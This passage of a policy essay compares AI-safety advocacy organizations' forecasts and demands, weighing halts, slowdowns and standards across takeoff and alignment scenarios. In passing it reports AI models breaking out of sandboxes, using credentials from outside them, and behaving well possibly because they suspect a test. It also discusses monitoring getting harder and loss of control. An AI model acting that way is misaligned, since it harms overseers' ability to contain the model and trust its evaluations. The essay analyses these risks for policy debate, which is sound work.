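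Some leading Democrats now want much the same things as the signatories. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a plan that included third-party evaluation (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, which goes well beyond the September letter.

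The letter deserves little credit for this. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for strong federal standards and independent testing in a Senate speech on 15 September, the day before the signatories wrote. Some Democrats already supported these ideas, and the summer's incidents probably did more than any letter to spread them.

### Why groups with different scenarios could agree

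Independent evaluation is useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. If it is easy, evaluators can find the remaining faults for developers to fix. If it is hard, passing an evaluation proves little, but failing one is still informative and might persuade a government to act. Bourgon can therefore support evaluation without trusting a model that passes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund could use the same evaluators to check whether a model helps terrorists make biological weapons, which would be worth knowing even if nobody built superintelligence.

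Binding standards suit many scenarios because the signatories don't specify what the standards would require. A regulator could require better protection for model weights, which would help against theft, or forbid companies to automate AI research, which would help against a fast takeoff. Someone who expects slow progress can imagine officials improving the standards after each accident, while someone who expects a takeoff lasting a few months can imagine them setting strict limits before it starts. The same legal power could produce very weak standards if the officials thought the danger was a hoax.

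A federal floor provides some protection against weak or late federal standards, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois would remain in force and other states could pass stricter ones. This appeals to groups with short timelines, which consider a gap in regulation too risky, and to groups with long timelines, which may want to see how different state rules work. It also appeals to organizations that mainly want to protect state laws on other harms from AI.

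The signatories made one statement about the danger, describing the risks from frontier AI as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". This is notable coming from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Action Fund, which say little in their main policy documents about what they expect. But people who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 2 to 90 percent could sign that statement. The letter gives no date for superintelligence, no estimate of takeoff speed and no view on how hard alignment is.

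### When a model fails

The letter also leaves open what should happen when a model fails its evaluation. Suppose evaluators run a new agent 1,000 times on a sealed network and it breaks out three times. If the company planned to run the agent 100,000 times a day, the same rate would mean 300 breakouts a day. All the signatories would probably call that a failure, but their platforms suggest different responses.

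Under the Illinois law that Encode supported, an auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety plan, and the company might face a fine if it had not. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let officials halt work on the model for 72 hours and then ask a court for more time. Under Kokotajlo's Plan A, competitors and foreign governments would see the results and could press the company's regulator to intervene. MIRI would treat the failure as another reason to stop frontier development everywhere.

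They might disagree even more about a second test. Suppose the company retrains the agent and it completes another 1,000 runs without breaking out. If the retraining had changed nothing, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the agent has probably improved. But if the true breakout rate had fallen only to one in 1,000, it would happen about 37 percent of the time, and the agent would still break out about 100 times a day in use. These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. A regulator who thinks alignment is fairly easy might ask for 10,000 more runs and then approve the agent. By MIRI's reasoning, no number of clean runs would be enough unless someone understood why the agent had stopped breaking out.

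Some bills in Congress partly answer the question. The reported Senate draft would let the government keep an unsafe model off the market, and a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Neither power settles what evidence a company would need to start again. Senators could leave that to a regulator, as the signatories did, but the regulator would have to choose between the signatories' scenarios the first time a model failed.

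## How well beliefs predict demands

The signatories of the Senate letter agreed on three demands, though they expected very different things from AI. Comparing all ten organizations gives a better idea of how closely demands usually follow beliefs. In this table, S, P and I mark stated, personal and inferred beliefs. A dash means a group's main policy documents contain no clear view.

| Organization | Main demand | Timelines | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Other risks counted |
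|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | International halt | Superhuman AI is imminent (S) | Under a decade, perhaps much less (P) | Very hard, with extinction the default (S) | Misuse, war, lock-in of a bad regime (S) |
| PauseAI | Pause on frontier training until safety is shown | Small but realistic chance that superintelligence is very close (S) | Sudden jump possible (S) | May be unsolvable (S) | Domination by one company or country (S) |
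| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Possibly within a few years (S) | Fast (I) | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence (S) | Hacking (I) |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it | – | Fast enough to need limits on self-improvement (I) | Unsolved (I) | Concentrated power, lost jobs (S) |
| AI Futures Project | Verified US–China slowdown | AI research fully automated around the end of 2028 (P) | Months, without a deal (S) | Probably solvable with enough time (P) | Concentrated power, war, unemployment, misuse (P) |
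| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip security and manufacturing | "Relatively soon" (P, 2023) | Fast takeoff plausible (P) | Loss of control likely if AI research runs itself at full speed (P) | Malicious use, rivalry with China (S) |
| Encode | Disclosure and audits | Risks could be high within a year or two (P) | Slow enough for warnings (I) | – | Misuse, harm to children, concentrated power (S) |
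| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal standards and inspection | Institutions have time to work (I) | Open question (S) | – | Weapons, hacking, lost jobs, harm to children (S) |
| GovAI | Reporting on automated research, outside checks | Most AI research automated within a few years (P) | Uncertain (P) | – | Terrorism, lost jobs (P) |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Chip-export enforcement, early access for defenders | – | – | – | Hacking, biological weapons, military accidents (P) |

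MIRI's view on timelines has become firmer. In 2024 it would not rule out superhuman AI within a year or two, and by April 2026 it was calling smarter-than-human AI "imminent". GovAI's beliefs all get a P because its research posts, such as *New Survey* by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, carry a notice that they represent their authors' views and not the organization's.

Most of the dashes belong to the groups with the mildest demands, and none of the last four has a clear view on how hard alignment is. This may be a result of their demands rather than a cause. A group that wants the whole world to stop AI development has to explain why nobody could make AI safe in time, but a group that wants incident reports doesn't, because the reports are useful however hard alignment is. So it is hard to tell whether these groups ask for less because they are more optimistic.

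### Similar forecasts, different demands

MIRI and the AI Futures Project provide the best comparison. Their forecasts are similar, but MIRI advocates a halt and the AI Futures Project advocates a slowdown. Part of that difference comes from their disagreement over whether AI could help solve alignment, which fits the idea that beliefs about AI drive demands. But they also disagree about how long a treaty would last, so Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, could switch to advocating a halt without changing his beliefs about AI.

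GovAI's demands are harder to explain by beliefs alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues forecast dates close to Kokotajlo's but ask for much less, and their uncertainty about takeoff explains only part of the difference. Their choice of co-authors may explain some of the rest, since employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably hesitate to sign a paper demanding strict limits on their own companies. Hendrycks and Revanur also sound more alarmed than the platforms of the Action Fund and Encode suggest.

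Groups with different forecasts can also make similar demands. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could march with PauseAI and still find MIRI's book badly overconfident. Solving alignment would remove ControlAI's main reason for a ban but not the Future of Life Institute's worry about concentrated power.

Every group in the table that wants to stop frontier development or ban superintelligence appears to think that alignment is unsolved. But several people with alarming views lead groups with modest platforms, so pessimism about alignment seems far from sufficient for the strongest demands. It may be close to necessary, though Irreplaceable's walkout demanded a freeze without taking any position on alignment. The ten organizations also share some staff and funders, so they are not ten independent cases.

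### An expected-value example

A worried group might still ask for little if it thinks governments would refuse anything more. A simple calculation shows how this could work. A policy's expected reduction in risk equals the risk of catastrophe, times the share of that risk the policy would remove, times its chance of adoption. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation leaves out each policy's downsides.

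Suppose someone puts the risk at 30 percent. They think a halt would remove 90 percent of that risk but has only a 2 percent chance of adoption, so pursuing it lowers the expected risk by 0.54 percentage points (0.30 × 0.90 × 0.02). They think disclosure laws would remove only 5 percent of the risk but have a 50 percent chance of adoption, which lowers the expected risk by 0.75 points. This person would favour disclosure laws, even though they would leave 95 percent of the risk in place.

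If takeoff is so fast that most reports arrive too late, disclosure might remove only 1 percent of the risk. It would then gain 0.15 points, less than the halt would. The effect could be similar if alignment is hard, because the test results that companies disclosed would mean little.

The order also reverses if the chance of a halt rises from 2 to 3 percent, which makes the halt worth 0.81 points. Nobody can estimate political odds that precisely. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore support different policies because of a difference in political judgement too small for either to defend.

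The size of the risk, by contrast, can't change which policy ranks higher, because it multiplies both results. At a risk of 3 percent, the halt gains 0.054 points and disclosure 0.075. The size matters once the calculation includes the policies' drawbacks. Delaying new medicines for decades might be worthwhile to remove most of a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, but not to remove most of a far smaller one.

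An organization also has to consider how much its own work would change the odds. A campaign that raised the chance of a halt from 2 to 3 percent would gain 0.27 points. On the original assumptions, a disclosure campaign would have to raise its chance of success by 18 percentage points to match that. An increase that large might be realistic in a state where few other groups are lobbying, but it is ambitious in Congress.

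### Judgements about what can pass

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, shows how political judgement can shape a platform. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the center worried most about biological weapons, intelligence explosions and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence to AI. The center wanted the government to be able to impose a pause but wasn't advocating one, even though those fears could easily support a ban on automated research.

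Its main demand was mandatory private audits of the most advanced models, with a small government office that could block the deployment of any model whose audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe conceded that such policies could not guarantee safety or permanently prevent companies from deploying superintelligence, but he expected them to catch many of the flaws most likely to cause an accidental catastrophe within a few years.

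The center published a model law in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to appeal to Republicans. The new version relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The center also produced a yearly list of smaller measures that seemed easier to pass. Green-Lowe attributes the rewrite to politics and mentions no change in the center's view of the danger. This is better evidence of how well beliefs predict demands than a comparison between organizations, because the same group changed its demands while its beliefs about the danger apparently stayed the same.

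MIRI makes a similar adjustment with its off switch, which it thinks may also appeal to people who worry mainly about terrorism or geopolitical instability.

Supporters of a pause and supporters of safety standards can both cite polls. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal cited polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans supported a pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21, and to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. These results are compatible, since someone might support a pause when it is the only policy offered and still prefer standards. The survey supports the view that standards are easier to pass than a ban, but Congress has enacted neither.

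### How the Center for AI Policy ended

Funding is another possible explanation for differences between platforms. In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the center would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, though it had only reached its full staff of ten that January. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* later reported that the center had shut down for lack of funding.

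A former staff member gives a fuller account in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. The center had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and two founding members left early. After talking to people familiar with the funders, the former staff member came to give these mistakes more weight. But funders also hold advocacy to a very high standard, partly because it can backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or by locking in a bad law. The former staff member's best guess is that about 2.5 percent of AI safety spending goes to direct advocacy, though it could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent.

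Funders can therefore decide which demands have a paid advocate in Washington. When the center closed, the former staff member knew of no other advocacy group drafting federal legislation that could substantially reduce the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation has since partly filled that gap with its August 2026 blueprint.

There is less reason to think that funders punish ambitious demands. MIRI and PauseAI ask for much more than the Center for AI Policy did, and both are still operating. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, supported the center, Encode, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A commenter on the former staff member's account says the grantmaker also funds PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence but has funded Encode. If donors dictated platforms, groups with the same donor should make more similar demands.

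The professional background of funders' staff may have a broader effect. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* estimates that major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and that AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate. More than ten fellowships train researchers, while none prepares people to go directly into advocacy. These figures come from someone arguing for more advocacy funding, so they deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, they help explain why the field produces far more research papers than campaigns.

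### Legal status, audience and staff

Legal status doesn't predict demands very well. Two lobbying organizations, Encode and the Action Fund, have milder platforms than two charities, MIRI and the AI Futures Project, but ControlAI, which also lobbies, campaigns for a ban.

Legal status matters more for raising money. Donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), and many foundations can't give to one at all. The former staff member estimates that this closes off about 38 percent of American giving, which made fundraising harder for the Center for AI Policy regardless of its demands.

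An organization's audience has a clearer effect on how it presents its platform. PauseAI says that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand". Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, according to his former colleague. A think tank that writes for export-control officials can explain several ways to check a chip's location because those officials need the details. Audience explains why PauseAI's demand is simple but not why it is so strict, since a movement could rally just as easily behind a milder demand, such as a ban on deepfakes.

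Staff background seems to matter too. A former congressman leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the kind of regulator that Congress has created for other industries. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, leads the work with Congress at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. The group presents superintelligence as a national security risk and looks for politically viable proposals. MIRI's demand for a halt fits its long history of alignment research.

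Still, background might be an effect of a group's demands as well as a cause. A group that has already decided to seek modest federal legislation has good reason to hire people who know Congress. Background can also affect demands through beliefs. For example, someone who has worked on alignment for twenty years without solving it will probably think it is hard. In such cases, background doesn't compete with beliefs as an explanation.

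### What surveys of experts add

The most direct evidence comes from Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Two-thirds were academics and about 9 percent were safety researchers. Field asked them when people should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. They also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. Agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave averaged 1.8 among those who thought people should never build AGI and 3.4 among those who wanted it soon.

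In this sample, beliefs about control were correlated with preferences about development. However, only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. It is also unclear which causes which, since someone excited about AGI may find it easy to believe in a reliable off button. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, most of them warnings about AI or other technologies. The passages hardly changed anyone's beliefs, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a change in beliefs would also change preferences.

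Interviews suggest that people who agree about a danger can still disagree about the remedy. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them.

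The sceptics mostly doubted that red lines would work. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, can stop reflecting the danger it is supposed to measure, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Some also worried that AI might cross a line without doing any harm, and that governments would then block useful research. These researchers resemble the people at GovAI and Encode, who can take automated research very seriously and still ask for reports.

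Field and colleagues also found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. This fits the idea that workplaces shape beliefs, though people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the sample was not random.

The table also leaves out how much risk people are willing to accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), supported by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, about 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. They largely agreed about timelines: 63 percent expected systems like AGI by 2032, and 80 percent by 2035. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside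 human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

The practitioners were also deeply divided over how much risk was acceptable. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would personally accept, 61 percent put their estimate at or above their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include people whose estimate equalled their limit in that figure, so somewhat fewer may have thought the risk was too high. Two officials could both estimate the risk at 10 percent, but if one would accept 15 percent for the sake of AI's benefits and the other only 1 percent, only the second has a strong reason to want drastic action.

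Other surveys cover only part of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, where catastrophic could mean $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. The panel also thought practical measures would reduce the risks, though several would stay at 10 percent or more. These answers help estimate two of the three factors in the expected-value calculation, the size of the risk and the share a policy removes, but not the chance that the policy is adopted.

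Schuett and colleagues found overwhelming support for risk assessments and outside audits among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Such broad agreement is weak evidence of how beliefs affect demands, because people with quite different beliefs may have given the same answer.

None of these surveys compares advocacy organizations' forecasts with their platforms. Finke proposes asking American and Chinese AI experts which risks they expect and which remedies they find most promising, and expects contradictory answers at first. Researchers could survey advocates in a similar way, and also ask them how likely they think governments are to adopt each policy and what they would demand if they learned that takeoff would last ten years. If MIRI's staff still wanted a halt and Encode's still wanted disclosure laws, beliefs about takeoff speed would explain little of the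 difference between the two groups' demands.

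## How each platform fares if its scenario is wrong

Each group's platform will work well only in some futures. A twenty-year halt, for example, is needlessly long if researchers could have solved alignment in two. Evidence from 2026 bears on all three beliefs that divide the groups, but it is more informative about timelines than about alignment.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September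 2026. Even *AI 2027* underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right, but their median for a hacking test was 20 points too low.

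Most of these forecasts concern tests with known answers, and passing such tests doesn't show that AI can run a research programme. Forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. But in mathematics, AI has moved beyond tests. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Anyone whose long timelines depended on AI being unable to find new ideas should probably shorten them.

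### How far AI speeds up its own development

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed unaided 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

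An agent with a 46 percent chance of completing each such task would finish a project of ten in a row unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. At 90 percent per task, it would finish about a third of the time. Agents could therefore remain assistants for a long time and then become useful independent researchers rather quickly. In September, OpenAI cautioned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that research as a whole would probably speed up less than such measures indicate, because it has many other bottlenecks.

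OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the company tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

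The loss might be falling fast because AI is doing more of the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the loss should start falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should keep falling fast if AI is driving the improvement. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

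Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Loss may now be changing without a matching change in capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indexes don't show the break that appears in the loss figures.

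Those indexes do show an earlier change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the difference in timing might mean only that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

The best evidence that AI research still needs people comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The test covers only one problem, and newer models may do better, but an AI would have to find such methods to build a better successor without human help.

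Tom Davidson, who criticised part of the AI Futures Project's plan, now thinks full automation is considerably closer, but he has raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately. His *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) responds to an assessment of research at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, when AI does nearly all the work and experiments become the slowest step.

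### Better behaviour or better test-taking

Recent models behave much better in some safety tests. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, a closed environment, after deliberately removing some of its protections. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

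But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The improvement from 39 to 3.1 percent could mean that the model would behave just as well outside a test, or that it behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

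Testers could look only at the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion. Out of 1,000 runs, that would leave about 40. If the model broke out of the sandbox in 39 percent of those, testers would see about 16 breakouts and know something was wrong. If the rate were one in 1,000, they would most likely see none, though the model could still break out often once widely used. A model might also be suspicious without writing it down.

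Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, which considers testing AI systems, monitoring them during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. All three may get harder as AI improves. This weakens the case for platforms that would approve a model mainly because it passed its tests, though it doesn't show that alignment is hard.

### Four possible futures

Since the evidence leaves takeoff speed and alignment difficulty open, the table below covers every combination of the two. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one about a decade. Alignment is tractable if researchers can solve it in a few years with help from AI, and hard if that help isn't enough. Each policy is assumed to be in force, with the international agreement it needs, before AI research is fully automated.

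| Policy | Fast takeoff, hard alignment | Fast takeoff, tractable alignment | Slow takeoff, hard alignment | Slow takeoff, tractable alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Prevents disaster while it lasts, but delays AI's benefits for decades | Prevents a rushed mistake, but also delays the AI that could help | Prevents disaster, perhaps years before it has to | Adds little safety at a very high cost |
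| Prohibition | Works if it also covers automated research | Same protection, with more existing products still on sale | Regulators can adjust the list of forbidden abilities as they learn | Blocks useful research, but leaves many other uses |
| Slowdown | Buys years, then probably fails if regulators trust AI's alignment research | Gives researchers the time they lack | Adds time, but regulators may eventually approve a dangerous system | Costs some growth and a lot of monitoring |
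| Incremental measures | Produce warnings too late to use | Help careful companies, but leave them months to finish | Produce useful warnings, if governments then pass stronger laws | Probably enough, at a low cost |

**Fast and hard.** MIRI fears this scenario, in which only a halt or a broad prohibition would do much good. Neither guarantees a good outcome. *Alignment to Evil* warns that authoritarians could capture whatever official project eventually resumed the work. That risk is a reason to decide, before a halt begins, who would control such a project, but it is a weak argument for letting companies build something that nobody can control.

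In the **fast and tractable** scenario, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. In a forum comment, Davidson suggests that an international pause might be ten times as beneficial once AI can help significantly with the problems the pause is meant to solve. Suppose alignment needs two more years of work by researchers with very capable AI assistants. A two-year pause would be enough if it started once those assistants existed, but if it started today, much of the work would remain when it ended.

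The right moment to pause is hard to recognise. In a four-month takeoff, governments that start negotiating when the assistants appear will almost certainly be too late, so even a group that wants to pause later needs the treaty and the inspectors now. The AI Futures Project's plan handles this best, because it slows development first and stops it when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

**Slow and hard.** The incremental groups' platforms look better here than MIRI would expect. Companies and governments would see several generations of models fail in survivable ways, and governments could pass stricter laws each time. The danger is that models learn to pass the tests while still being unsafe, so the visible failures stop before the problem is solved.

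In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) wants governments to be able to restrain AI when safety requires it, and thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the trade-offs might later count against particular restraints. A group that accepts this position should check whether its measures would let a government stop development in year six, which disclosure laws alone would not do.

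**Slow and tractable.** A long halt does worst in this future. Suppose AI could eventually prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year. A twenty-year delay would then lead to 120 million more deaths, the same as the expected toll from a 1.5 percent chance of killing eight billion people. If the halt reduced the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would cause more expected deaths than it prevented. In a harder future, where it might reduce the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, it would prevent far more than it caused. These numbers are invented, and they leave out future generations, whose interests could strengthen the case for or against a halt.

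They also leave out the possibility that AI development never restarts. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers that unlikely because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. Grace also thinks the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, replies that progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause would end. But wolajacy also says chips would keep improving after the investors left, which sounds more like a long delay than a permanent end.

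*AI pause will likely backfire* raises a different objection, that any body strong enough to enforce a global pause would increase the risk of permanent tyranny too much. This objection is serious if alignment is tractable. But if alignment is hard, the alternative to weigh is extinction, and supporters of a halt can reasonably accept a greater risk of tyranny.

### The dispute over stopping alone

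Platforms also differ in what they leave behind when they fail. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the AI Futures Project's plan, raised this problem in *Against SURA* in the autumn of 2026. Alexander defines SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") as the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop racing even if they expect others to continue, and that safety-minded employees should resign.

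Alexander wants a global pause or slowdown but doesn't expect one. His fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for the most careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument that if careful people quit and careful companies stop, the race continues without them and the fallback gets worse. Alexander also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

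How much that matters depends on the odds. If a global pause had a 10 percent chance of happening and a 90 percent chance of going well, and the fallback had a 50 percent chance of going well, the overall chance of a good outcome would be 54 percent. A SURA campaign that raised the chance of a pause to 15 percent would then be worthwhile only if it left the fallback with at least about a 48 percent chance of going well. But if the fallback had only a 10 percent chance before the campaign, the campaign could cut that nearly in half without lowering the overall chance of a good outcome. If Alexander is right that SURA makes a pause less likely, the campaign reduces both the chance of a pause and the fallback's chance of going well.

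Three of the disagreements are therefore about facts:

- **Alignment during a race.** Mowshowitz is very unsure whether alignment is nearly hopeless under the fallback, and respects people who think it is.
- **Takeoff speed.** In an older comment, Alexander assumed a slow takeoff, with about a year in which major new models arrive months apart. In a much faster one, careful companies would have little time to use their lead.
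- **The effect of resignations.** Mowshowitz thinks that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic supports this to some extent, since it reportedly helped motivate the Senate's AI bill, but that bill stalled and was far from a global pause.

Some of the dispute is only about definitions. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that Alexander's definition excludes. One leading company would stop its frontier training, or all its capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume if no other company followed. The company would keep its careful employees and lose only part of its lead. MIRI's team estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, so a two-month trial would use up about a third of that lead.

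Alexander's second choice is for the most careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves. Irving doubts that a company's promise to stop if its rivals would stop is always easier to get than a pause. A company that makes this promise has to judge its rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

The AI Futures Project has since taken a position close to Irving's. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable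 and believes it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

Better forecasts would not settle the moral question. Vitalik Buterin, a donor to the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) that people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Any company can believe that it is the careful one and must therefore stay ahead, and if all companies act on that belief, they will race each other.

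*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he supports mutual nuclear disarmament but would not ask a country to give up its weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace prefers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government and a militia plans to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. A government that defeated the cartels would presumably arrest the militia too.

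Alexander's comparison assumes that it matters a great deal who wins and that no higher authority can stop both sides, whereas Pace's includes a government that can. In the actual race, the US government could stop every American company at once but couldn't stop a Chinese one without a deal or an attack. So Alexander's comparison fits relations between countries better, while Pace's is a good argument for domestic law.

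Most of the ten organisations avoid the problem by asking for international agreements or for rules that cover all their country's developers. ControlAI is more exposed, because it wants each country to pass a ban without waiting for the others. A British ban would barely affect the fallback, since most of the leading companies are American, but a permanent American ban without an international agreement would remove it almost completely. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to such a ban, although it would also have the government seek agreements with other countries.

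### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

MIRI's demands for a halt might do some good even if a halt would be a mistake, because they could make federal inspectors look reasonable by comparison. But they could also make the whole field look extreme, which could harm even groups that never asked for a halt.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this on other movements in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical group. Support for the moderate group rose when the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

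That makes it poor evidence for the usual claim about AI. MIRI and PauseAI have radical demands, but they pursue them with books, draft treaties and peaceful marches. The experiments don't suggest that polite calls for a halt would help Americans for Responsible Innovation win votes for inspections. An experiment could test this by showing some voters that group's blueprint alone and others the blueprint next to MIRI's treaty.

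AI advocates' experience so far is ambiguous. When Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, the Alliance for Secure AI could present itself as more measured, which is roughly how the effect is supposed to work. But Sneha Revanur of Encode suspects that SB 1047 provoked a backlash by asking for too much. Nobody knows how milder proposals would have fared without either bill.

Climate activism may also be a misleading model for what a radical wing can win. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo credits climate activists with getting money into renewable energy but thinks alignment research is much harder to accelerate, because progress is harder to measure and funding is less of a bottleneck. A government that wants to placate climate protesters can pay for wind farms, which will reduce emissions. If it tried to placate PauseAI by doubling its alignment research budget, it might be no closer to knowing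 how to make superintelligence safe.
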